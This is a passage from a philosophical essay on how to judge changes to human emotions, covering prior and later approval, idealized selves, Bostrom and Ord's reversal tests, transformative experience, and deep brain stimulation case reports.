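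| Species-relativism | Worse by human standards | Unclear, because human values have changed too |
| Realism | Worse if his children matter whatever he thinks | Worse if the new values miss more of what matters |
| Constructivism | His wife has reason to regret it, but he may not | Perhaps nobody has reason to regret it |
| Yudkowsky's view | Worse | Worse, even if nobody minds |

Only realists can condemn random replacement without relying on human values at any point, but they have to show that our present values are closer to the truth than random ones would be. Yudkowsky can condemn it even if everyone is happy with the result, because children are neglected and people suffer, not because anyone prefers otherwise. But his standard has its content only because humans value what they do. Relativists, constructivists and Agar all have to appeal to somebody's standpoint, which for Agar is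 that of a species.

The disagreement matters less for a person deciding today whether to replace human emotions at random. Blackford finds it plausible that we have no alternative to choosing by our current values. Relativists, constructivists and Yudkowsky can all say that the result would probably be bad by those values, and so can realists who have an answer to Street. That is enough to support Yudkowsky's claim that random replacement is undesirable on average, if "undesirable" means undesirable by the values of the people considering it.

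The disagreement matters much more once the change has happened. If Daniel's wife could restore his old emotions by secretly putting a drug in his coffee, a constructivist might have to admit that Daniel had no reason to want them back. Yudkowsky could say that restoring them would make Daniel care about the right things again, but that wouldn't show that his wife was entitled to do it without his consent. Yudkowsky raises a similar question about forcing a psychopath to take a pill that would make him more human, and leaves it open.

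## Judging a change by the values held before it

Someone deciding whether to change an emotion can judge only by their present values. The simplest standard, prior approval, therefore counts a change as good if the person's existing values, taken together, favour it. What happened to Daniel, the father who woke up thrilled by staircases, fails this standard because the night before he loved his children and would have refused. Treating the medical student who feels faint at the sight of blood meets it. People can also apply the standard in advance, while they can still say no.

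The person's earlier values have to be taken together, because almost every change conflicts with something the person values. A woman who is terrified of flying may like having an excuse not to visit her in-laws. But if she cares more about seeing her sister in Canada, curing her fear would fit her values as a whole.

Judging a change by the values held before it doesn't show that one set of emotions is better than another. This standard would have counted against replacing Daniel's devotion as a father, but now that he loves staircases instead, it counts against changing him back. It can help someone decide whether to accept a change, but it gives Daniel's wife little basis for saying that his old emotions were better.

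### Wanting to want something else

People don't always choose to keep the emotions they have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an explanation in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something or not to do it, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a certain desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires, but that only humans seem able to want to be different from how they are.

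Suppose a man feels jealous whenever his wife has lunch with a colleague. He wants to go through her phone, and he wishes he didn't want to. A woman who grew up among racists sincerely believes that race doesn't matter, yet she feels uneasy when a black family moves in next door and would love to be rid of the feeling. If a safe treatment existed, it would meet the standard of prior approval in both cases, even though it would change what these people feel and want. Both would approve because of values they already hold, such as trust and fairness. Yudkowsky similarly expects people to drop old moral rules only when higher ones require it.

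Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act, and called the latter a second-order volition. An actor rehearsing Othello might want to feel jealous for a few weeks without wanting jealousy to determine how he acts in his marriage. He has a second-order desire for jealousy, but it gives him no reason to become permanently jealous.

Second-order desires can also be the ones at fault. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps a runaway slave out of friendship while believing that this is wicked. If offered a pill to remove his sympathy, he might well have thought he ought to take it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why a desire about desires should outrank the desire it is about, since both are just desires. Prior approval doesn't require that ranking, because it counts all of a person's values, including Huck's affection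 for his friend. But someone then has to weigh those values against each other, which Huck doesn't know how to do.

### What a wiser self would approve

A natural remedy is to ask what Huck would approve of if he knew more and had thought it through. Ideal-advisor theories define a person's good in this way. On these theories, a change is good for you if a fully informed and reflective version of you would want it for you as you actually are. The phrase "as you actually are" matters because the advisor's needs differ from yours. For example, she may want you to have a textbook that she, being fully informed, doesn't need.

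Two of Carlsmith's examples show how this can justify losing an emotion. Alfred adores his puppy, which is really a simple robot that aliens built and has no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring whether it was happy. Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend. Neither wants to change now, so relying on prior approval alone would leave them as they are.

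In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out humankind's extrapolated volition and act on it. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sort of wish his volition. Humankind's extrapolated volition is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to being "the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It is coherent where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

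Yudkowsky's fullest example for one person concerns Fred's decision to murder a man called Steve. The AI can read Fred's mind, and it proceeds roughly like this:

1. It takes Fred's decision and his stated reason, which is that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped.
2. It looks at Fred's other values. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.
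3. It predicts how those values will develop. Fred will eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger anyway.
4. It traces where the decision came from. Fred hates Steve, and the rest is rationalization.
5. It works out what Fred would think if he hated Steve less. He would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him.

Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. But step 5 is an imagined emotional change, and a different procedure could leave the hatred alone, weaken Fred's scruples, and produce a Fred who was glad to see Steve dead. Yudkowsky reduces the hatred because Fred wants to be someone who doesn't hate. The conclusion therefore still depends on a second-order desire, though one better supported than Huck's, because Fred would keep it even if he lost his false beliefs.

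Yudkowsky trusts the result less the further the imagined person is from the real one. He calls the distance short if Fred would readily agree once somebody explained the conclusion, medium if persuading him would take long education and argument, and long if he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks friends should normally stop at short distances, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to run their lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. By the same rule, a doctor could not cure Fred of an emotion over his protests, even if she was sure he would thank her later.

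Yudkowsky also suggests giving more weight to our distant future selves' warnings than to their recommendations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That is a reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but probably not a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Applied to emotions, the rule favours caution about permanently removing a feeling, even one that seems pointless now.

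### Faults that people approve of

A contented bigot doesn't want to lose his contempt, so judging a change only by whether he approves of it beforehand would let him keep it. The same rule would even have let segregationists make their contempt permanent, if they had been able to edit their emotions. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in machines, because a machine that always judged by a fixed utility function wouldn't let anyone correct it. He also points out that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and wonders which of our own habits will horrify people later. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

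The idealized form fixes some of these faults. A bigot whose contempt depends on false beliefs would lose his reason for it once he knew the facts. Carlsmith describes Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano although he knows the money could save several lives from malaria. If he vividly imagined those lives, he would want to donate the money instead.

Reflection doesn't always make people kinder, though. In Carlsmith's example, Giovanni believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. These beliefs can't all be true. When asked to give one up, he decides that the cases must differ, and he keeps buying suits.

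Carlsmith also accepts that someone could want as much suffering as possible and be perfectly consistent. Idealizing that person's values would reveal no mistake. Defenders of the standard could reply that few real people are like this, and that even cruel people usually care about something their cruelty damages. That seems true, but because the standard itself doesn't rule out cruelty, its success then depends on facts about human psychology.

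### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and you, an altruist, learn that it would convert you too. As far as anyone can tell, it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Carlsmith asks whether your ideal self should read it. Today you would call the effect brainwashing, but afterwards you would say the book had opened your eyes. Having your ideal self read every book might not help, because the order could matter. Someone who reads the egoist novel first may dismiss the altruists' books as sentimental, while someone who reads those books first may find the novel unconvincing.

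Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He calls it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and he allows that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different final ones. When there was too much spread, he wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

One reply is that all sensible ways of changing might eventually lead to the same values, and Carlsmith agrees that they might. But nobody knows that they do, and people with firm convictions could lose something they care about by relying on it.

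He also considers tolerating some vagueness. His possible ideal selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can safely say that doing so would be a mistake for him. Random replacement is a similarly easy case. However Daniel had reflected beforehand, he would almost certainly have refused to care about staircases instead of his children. Jealousy is much harder, because one reflective version of a husband might decide that it was a form of insecurity and another that it was part of loving someone. The idealized standard is therefore least helpful with modest changes, which are the ones people might actually want.

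### Choosing how to idealize

Carlsmith thinks an ideal self that really had all the relevant information would be more like a god than a better-informed version of the person. He imagines one called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says these patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. It is unclear whether he has seen something precious or turned into an alien. Turning Joe into galaxy Joe would change him more than almost any emotional change people might want to judge, so we would also need a standard for judging the idealization.

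Carlsmith looks for that standard in three places, starting with full information. Full information would correct Alfred's mistake about his puppy. But facts don't determine how much a person should care about honesty compared with kindness, so galaxy Joe still has to resolve his conflicts somehow. Requiring him to do so calmly, or with great empathy, is already a value judgement.

We could instead let people's present views about reflection decide how to idealize them. Many people have no settled views about this, and some would choose badly. For example, one person might refuse to hear anything that threatened a comforting belief. If present views decide how to idealize people, nothing can show that this person has chosen the wrong method.

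A method of emotional change can't be judged by whether people would choose it if they were more idealized. That test is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. It is also too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely describe the process as seeing the light.

Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." His first procedure only has to be good enough to be used to find the procedure people would prefer, which can then replace it. People correct themselves in a similar way. A woman might trust her usual way of thinking things over until she sees that it would make her give up a friendship, and then start to doubt it. The reply makes idealizing less rigid, but the result can still depend on where the process began.

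Carlsmith concludes, more radically, that no ideal self has the final say, though he says he hasn't worked it all out. When a friend worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. In his view, ideal selves are advisors, and the actual person has to decide whom to listen to.

That seems right about what people can do, but it weakens the standard. If Fred may overrule his ideal self, then a change has prior approval whenever Fred chooses it after taking advice, and it is harder to say that a careful choice was wrong. He could still be wrong about facts, as Alfred's puppy is a robot whatever Alfred chooses.

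### The reversal tests

People may also approve of their present emotions only because they are used to them. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable power, 60.2% chose what they already had and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3% chose what they already had and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

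Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias. If people think that changing the level of something in either direction would have bad results overall, they need to explain why the present level is better than those on both sides of it. Most possible levels could be improved by a small change, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one couldn't. People who have no explanation should suspect themselves of the bias.

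Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence, but anger works as well. If a safe drug would make everybody a tenth less prone to anger, many people would object that bullies and dictators would have an easier time. If it would instead make everybody a tenth more prone to anger, the same people would probably object that there would be more fights and more frightened children. So they must think humanity already has roughly the right amount of anger, and they need to explain why.

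The strongest of three arguments against making people less prone to anger is that a population that was too placid might never overthrow a tyrant, although this risk has to be weighed against the wars that anger helps to start. The argument from evolution is weaker, because our ancestors had no police or courts and may have needed anger more than we do. The third argument is that any change would be disruptive, because laws and customs suit people with our present tempers, but the disruption would be temporary and the benefits could last.

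The present level of anger is also easier to defend than the present level of intelligence. A world without anger and a world of constant rage both sound bad, so the best level is probably somewhere in between, but that doesn't show that the present level is best. People might also reasonably want more anger about injustice and less about traffic, and a test that treats anger as a single quantity would miss this.

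The double reversal test is harder to escape. Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison that slightly damages everyone's brain and a permanent treatment that makes up for it. Adapted to anger, it goes like this:

1. A pollutant gets into the water and makes everybody a tenth more prone to anger. Nobody can remove it.
2. Scientists develop a safe treatment that permanently lowers anger by the same amount. Should people take it to get back to normal?
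3. Years later the pollutant begins to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will end up a tenth calmer than they are today. Should they look for a new irritant to keep their tempers as they were?

Anyone who would take the treatment and leave out the irritant has, at first sight, a strong reason to favour lowering anger now. They have already allowed for disruption and risk in their answers, since people in the story would face those too.

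We can test a proposal to raise anger by imagining a pollutant that makes everyone placid. People take a permanent treatment that restores their tempers, and then the pollutant clears, which leaves them a tenth angrier than they are today. Many would want to calm themselves down again. If so, the test gives them no reason to raise anger now. Someone who would restore the old level of anger both times evidently thinks that level is worth some trouble to keep, but still has to explain what makes it so good.

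The answers may partly reflect a dislike of interfering, especially with the water supply. Bostrom and Ord set aside moral rules of that kind and ask only about consequences, so it helps to imagine that each person can choose for themselves. The tests don't always support change. Making everyone four inches taller would require altering clothes, buildings and cars for no obvious benefit, and Bostrom and Ord think we could reasonably leave height alone. Someone can also be attached to their own temper without being mistaken. In another experiment, about 90% of students who had received either a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap, and Bostrom and Ord allow that they may have grown fond of what they had.

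Both tests let the person decide which consequences are good, so someone who enjoys fighting could follow every step and conclude that they should be angrier.

### A man with nothing to choose by

Greg Egan's science fiction story *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997) is about Mark, who has almost no preferences left to consult. At 12, he gets a brain tumour that floods him with a natural chemical that signals happiness. The treatment kills both the tumour and the brain cells that respond to the chemical, and he spends the next 18 years unable to enjoy anything. Doctors then fill the gaps in his brain with an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. They hope his surviving memories will narrow it down to tastes of his own.

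The trimming doesn't happen. Mark enjoys everything that any of the 4,000 enjoyed. He gives every piece of music and every painting at least 18 out of 20, and finds everybody he meets beautiful. So the doctors give him imaginary sliders that let him set how much he likes each thing. He turns Beethoven down from 19 to 10, and the music becomes merely pleasant.

Mark can't use prior approval to decide where to put the sliders for music, because his feelings equally favour becoming a lover of Bach and becoming a lover of Chuck Berry. Daniel, whose emotions are random, is better off in this respect because he at least has definite preferences.

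Mark chooses better when another of his values has survived. He could be happy with almost any kind of body, and he chooses to like a lean one because he doesn't want to die of a heart attack at 55. He lets himself love running because he isn't deceiving himself or hurting anyone, two rules he says he took from "the dead child inside me". But those rules don't help him decide whether to be straight or gay. The network makes him equally attracted to men and women, and he wants to settle on one. He knows which choice would be easier, but he wonders whose life he would be living if he just took the easiest path.

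Eventually he picks someone more or less at random. He turns his interest in other people down to almost nothing, then slowly raises it while a stranger called Julia browses in the bookshop where he works. The higher he sets the sliders, the more he wants to raise them, so he sticks to limits he set beforehand. Even this arbitrary choice depends on his wish to love one person above all others, a wish he thinks nearly all the donors shared.

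The difficulty doesn't depend on the fictional technology, because anyone who tried to approve all their values from scratch would have no values left to judge them by. When Julia leaves him, Mark could use the sliders to make himself happy at once, but he doesn't. He later reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head too, and that 4,000 more people don't make much difference.

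## Judging a change by the values held after it

Under the standard of later approval, a change is good if the values the person holds afterwards, taken together, favour it. This standard gives the right result for romantic love. Young children tend to find kissing disgusting, so a six-year-old who had to approve romantic love before it could develop might well refuse, and most adults would call the refusal a mistake.

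Judging a change by the values held after it is attractive because only the changed person knows what the new state is like. The six-year-old is guessing about love, just as any human would be guessing about the emotions in Bear's novel. The standard also rules out some changes, such as when a Parkinson's patient's drugs make him gamble and he comes to wish he had never taken them.

### Not knowing what it will be like

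The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You will never get another chance, and if you accept, you can't change back. Friends who have accepted tell you they love it, but that you can't understand why until you become a vampire yourself. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned without living through it, and also changes something important about what they care about.

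Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. People usually make big decisions by imagining life each way and choosing the one they would rather live. Paul argues that childless people can't do this, because they don't know what being a parent will be like for them or what they will care about once they are. Friends can describe only their own experience of parenthood.

Some philosophers think people can know more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Paul answered that someone with that much experience has already been transformed. Kind thinks the difficulty is a matter of degree, so a person with a good imagination could use an evening's babysitting as a starting point for imagining parenthood. That seems plausible for parenthood, but much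 less so for an emotion that nobody has ever had.

People who can't imagine the new state could ask those already in it. *Arguing with the Vampire*, by the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019), explores this idea in a dialogue between a professor and a vampire friend. The vampire says she has talked to hundreds of other vampires and none of them has any regrets. She adds that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, so the experience of others may be a better guide than imagination. Relying on that experience doesn't mean surrendering autonomy, just as a person who stays home from the beach because of the weather forecast hasn't surrendered theirs.

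The professor answers with a passage from Paul's book in which a vampire bites a vegetarian neighbour against her will. The neighbour now loves being a vampire, but she would say so whether the life really is wonderful or the bite just makes people think it is.

What we ask the changed person also matters. In one study that Bloom cites, about 900 employed women rated time with their children as less enjoyable than watching TV or shopping. In other research, parents reported more meaning in their lives than people without children did. A parent could easily be less happy than before and still be glad to have had the child. Later approval depends on all of the person's values, so this parent's change would pass.

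According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it is pleasant. That gives a curious person a reason to accept Dracula's offer. But it doesn't help to tell good changes from bad ones, because a bad change can also bring discovery, as when Daniel learned what it is like to be thrilled by a staircase.

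### Giving every self a say

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. The values a person holds while childless might favour one choice, and those they hold as a parent the other. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew explains that he came to treat himself as a group of selves with different values. In the resulting book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he combines a person's present beliefs about what is likely with a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. The University of Bristol's page on the project compares this to pooling several climate scientists' judgements into one estimate of sea-level rise.

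Suppose Nadia, a competitive swimmer, could take a treatment that would permanently remove her drive to win. The figures below are invented. Her present self scores each option out of 10, and the future score comes from the self she would become if she chose that option.

| Option | Past Nadia | Present Nadia | Future Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the drive | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Lose the drive | 2 | 4 | 9 |

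With equal weights, keeping the drive scores 7 and losing it scores 5, so she should turn the treatment down. If the future Nadia gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, keeping the drive scores 6.3 and losing it scores 7.8. Losing the drive scores higher whenever the future self has more than 60% of the weight and the past and present selves split the rest equally.

The verdict therefore depends on how she weights each self. She could weight each one by how long it will last, but then a young person's future selves would nearly always outweigh the present one. She could instead give less weight to selves who are less like her present self, but then the more a treatment would change her, the less the resulting self would count. That would be close to judging the change by prior approval.

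Weighting offers some protection against random replacement. Suppose Daniel, if left alone, would always have rated his life as a father at 8. His old selves rate the staircase life at 0, and his new self rates it at 10. The change then scores higher only if the new self has more than 80% of the weight. But a treatment might produce someone who rated his new life at 1,000, and that rating would outweigh almost any others. Capping the scores at 10 prevents this, but Nadia would then have to explain why one self's 10 is worth the same as another's, and it isn't obvious how she could.

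### Changes that bring their own approval

Yudkowsky warns in *Changing Emotions* that after the wrong shift "you won't want to change back". This is the main objection to judging a change by whether people approve of it afterward, because a change that makes people like the result will pass, however bad it is. A surgeon could make any operation on the emotions pass by adding a step that left the patient delighted with it.

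Later approval can also favour two opposite choices. If Nadia keeps her drive, she may be glad she kept it, and if she loses it, she may be glad it's gone. Either choice would then count as right, so later approval can't help her decide.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether people judge it legitimate afterwards. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Sunstein object that people sometimes approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

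How serious this problem is depends on what changes. Bloom's vampire asks the professor whether he would refuse a jazz appreciation course because he doesn't like jazz now. Refusing would be silly, since the course would simply give him more music to enjoy. But the professor also thinks it is wrong to treat people as food, and the prospect of losing that belief is a reason for him to stay human. Later approval works well enough as a test for changes in taste, but badly for changes that hurt other people, as Daniel's love of staircases hurts his children.

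People also come to accept bad situations without anyone altering their brains. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that shrink to fit what a person can get. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who apparently felt no anger about their condition until they learned from a government programme that things could be different. She concluded that satisfaction isn't enough, and listed things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health.

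A defender of the later-approval standard could reply that approval counts only when people know about the alternatives and can have them. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch. This reply handles Nussbaum's example, because the women stopped accepting their situation once they were better informed, but it doesn't handle the case of Daniel, who remembers his old emotions well and still wouldn't take them back.

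We also risk the opposite mistake of explaining away other people's contentment whenever we wouldn't share it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people are too quick to explain away what disabled people say when they call their lives good. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, also thinks that patients who have adapted their goals to a disorder can still hold those goals as their own. So we can't dismiss a preference just because it adapted to circumstances. We also need a reason to think the person has lost something, and we can't judge that from their approval.

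### Patients who can switch a change off

Deep brain stimulation makes it possible to ask the same person about a change before and after it happens, more than once. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and a stimulator in the chest, mostly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Most of the effects last only while the current is on.

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man who had been receiving stimulation for Parkinson's disease for three years when it made him manic. He became megalomaniac and chaotic and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement came back, but he could no longer get out of bed, and they found no setting in between. He had to choose between living in a nursing home with a clear mind and living in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. His doctors considered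 him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, and he chose the ward.

The man gave his approval beforehand, and later approval couldn't have confirmed it, because the doctors considered him incompetent when he was manic. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, points out the paradox that the man used his autonomy to give it up, along with the ability to change his mind. Glannon thinks the doctors should have offered to stop the stimulation later and ask him again, although he would have been entitled to refuse. Other people would choose differently. Freud, for example, had a painful oral cancer for years and took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he wanted to think clearly.

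The neurologist Matthis Synofzik had a patient who wanted more of the change. He was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and his electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports how he rated his feelings out of 10 as Synofzik tried different settings:

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
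|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at about a normal level of both. The next day he felt fine, but he asked to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and the patient gave in. He later stopped coming to his check-ups. In 2012 Synofzik and two colleagues wrote that raising happiness this way is not necessarily unethical, but that nobody had shown it would do the patient good, and the treatment is very expensive.

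The man's request is better evidence than a plea made at 4 volts would have been, because he made it in an ordinary mood while remembering the higher setting. But he had felt that setting only briefly. Nautilus also describes an American woman, from a 1986 case report, who could control the current in an electrode that doctors had given her for chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it. She lost interest in her husband and children and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She evidently wanted to continue and sought help only when her family pressed her.

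Researchers who develop these devices are wary of using them to improve the moods of healthy people. Of the 23 interviewed for *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* (2022), 70% thought this would eventually be feasible, but all thought that ideally nobody should consider it yet.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes the mildest case, that of Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Stimulation reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild, and he began calling himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, without caring much about music. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was soon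 playing almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

Mr. B. wanted to hear different music when the device was on than when it was off, but that doesn't tell us which taste he wanted to have. He plainly approved of the change as a whole when the device was on, with good reason, because it had relieved an illness that dominated his life. His new taste in music could be a by-product of his new confidence. Nobody needs to decide which taste was really his, because neither did any harm.

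Denys, one of the psychiatrists who reported this case, also treated a young woman whose compulsions didn't improve with stimulation. She suddenly felt very happy, though, and begged him to leave the settings alone. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

Schermer uses this case to defend relying on a patient's later approval, under certain conditions. She considers a new outlook the patient's own if the patient identifies with it afterwards, and knows and accepts how it came about. Schermer notes that other writers require approval beforehand. She still thinks Denys was probably justified, because a doctor needn't grant every request a competent patient makes, and because the woman was no less disabled than before. But she allows that a well-informed patient might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to realistic misery.

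However, the current may also produce the feeling of identifying with the new outlook. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because both become part of one apparently coherent story. In their invented example, Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, it lowers her mood and she turns down a difficult operation that might prolong her life. When it is off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands the options equally well both times, so a test of competence wouldn't show which decision to follow. Real patients have shown changes in their aversion to risk, and Meier and D'Sa want doctors to offer to ask patients for their decision twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off.

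### A temporary change with a guaranteed return

The reader who suggested to Yudkowsky that changes be temporary proposed something similar for emotions in general. The altered person couldn't cancel the change back, so the original self would always decide. The reader imagined repeating such trials thousands of times, for whole lifetimes if necessary, before settling on anything.

This prevents a bad change from lasting just because the altered person approves of it. If Daniel had set a timer, he would have woken up loving his children again. The judge has also lived the other life, which Paul says a person must do to know what it is like.

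That knowledge may not fully survive the return. Yudkowsky expects memory to be a problem again when the man who became a woman changes back. A restored Daniel might remember climbing stairs all day and have no idea what he saw in it. He would then be judging the staircase life from the outside, much as he could have before the trial. But if the memory stayed vivid enough to bring back the thrill, he would no longer be quite the man who set the timer. Paul says some experiences are so intense that their effects can't be undone, even if the person can reverse the action. Some cases fall between these extremes, as people who have fallen out of love know, but a person who remembers more of what the experience was like will usually have been changed more by it.

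Deep brain stimulation leaves such traces. Meier and D'Sa explain that some effects take a few hours to wear off, that scarring from the electrodes is probably permanent, and that long use might make some reversible effects permanent. A patient also remembers what happened in the other state, so switching off the device never fully restores the earlier person. These lasting effects are a reason to try a new emotion for an hour rather than a century, although an hour may reveal little about living with it.

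Long trials also raise a problem about the person who exists during them. After a century, the altered person would have friends and projects, and perhaps children whom the original self won't love. Forcing that person to change back would seem less like keeping a promise than like repeating what random replacement did to Daniel. Other people would also have to live through the trial, and Daniel's children would get little comfort from knowing that their father's indifference would end in a year.

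Suppose the trial goes smoothly and the two selves simply disagree. Meier and D'Sa list five ways to deal with a patient who chooses differently with the device on and off:

- Follow the choice made in the patient's usual state.
- Follow the latest choice.
- Follow the earliest choice.
- Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state, and ask again.
- Change the treatments on offer until the patient picks the same one in both states.

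They don't recommend any one of these over the others, since that would mean taking sides on what a person's authentic self is. Showing patients their earlier reasons seems the most informative, but the stimulator is always on or off when patients read them, so they can never judge from a neutral position. The reader's trial has the same problem. It lets the original self decide, which prevents a stalemate but doesn't show that the original self is the better judge.

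The original self may also be divided. If most of a person wanted the new state and a smaller part thought it was wrong, the reader was inclined to side with the majority. If there was time, though, the reader preferred to wait and look for a change that every part could accept, or to take smaller steps. This resembles the last item on the list.

Requiring approval both before and after the change would be safer still, and Schermer says such approval from patients would be reassuring. But this requirement would block a cure for the contented bigot, who would welcome it only afterwards. It would also let a cruel man make himself crueller, since he would approve both times.

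### Whether leaving emotions alone is safe

The same reader argued that people can't avoid these difficulties by leaving their emotions as they are until somebody finds a better standard. People already change without choosing to, through adolescence, old age, strokes and falling in love. An emotion that stays the same can also do new harm in new surroundings, as the craving for sugar does. People whose grandparents envied the richest family in the village can now look at billionaires' holidays every morning. Their envy may be no stronger than their grandparents' was, but much more now provokes it.

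The reader is right that we can't keep everything about our emotional lives as it is. The reader also claims that changing our environment while keeping our emotions hasn't worked very well so far. That is easier to dispute, because people have kept roughly the same emotions for thousands of years, and they now live much longer and far fewer of their children die.

Changing an emotion can be dangerous even when keeping it is dangerous too. People can sometimes change their surroundings instead, and the person who envies billionaires could start by putting the phone away. If that fails, they can try to change the emotion next year, as long as they still want to. But someone who has removed the wrong emotion may no longer want to repair the damage. The reader's argument therefore supports starting with short, small trials, but it is a poor reason to rush into a large, irreversible change.

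## Judging an emotion by whether it fits its object

The contented bigot approves of his contempt, so asking for his approval won't help to cure him. A simpler complaint is that the people he despises aren't contemptible. An emotion fits its object when the object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits danger, grief fits loss, and contempt fits people who deserve it. By this standard, a change is good if it makes a person's emotions fit their objects better. Curing the bigot meets the standard whatever he thinks of it, but what happened to Daniel doesn't, because there is nothing shameful about rain.

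An emotion's strength should also fit its object. Slight nervousness fits a wobbly ladder, but terror doesn't. An emotion can also be missing where it would fit, as fear was in the patient S.M. after her amygdalae were destroyed.

The standard is harder to apply when a change removes some mistakes and adds others. Suppose a woman meets 100 dogs a year, two of them dangerous, and fears them all. Her fear fits only the two dangerous ones. If a drug removed her fear of dogs entirely, her reaction would fit the 98 harmless dogs, but one of the dangerous ones might maul her. To judge the change, someone has to decide how much each mistake matters, not just count the reactions that fit.

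### Fitting, useful and right

An emotion can fit its object and still be harmful. A climber stuck on a ledge is right to see the drop as dangerous, but he may be more likely to survive if his hands aren't shaking. It would be a mistake to infer from fear's unhelpfulness that the drop isn't dangerous. An emotion can also be useful without fitting. If a rich man paid £1,000 to anybody who sincerely admired him, people would have a good reason to want to admire him, but he wouldn't be any more admirable.

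People also confuse fit with moral approval. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named the mistake of arguing that an emotion doesn't fit because it is wrong to feel. Envy, for example, fits when a rival has something good that you lack, even if you think it wrong to be envious. A review of their 2023 book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke. There may be moral reasons not to be amused by it, but they don't prove that it isn't funny. Some philosophers think that a joke's cruelty can make it less funny, but they need to explain how, because it doesn't follow just from laughing being wrong.

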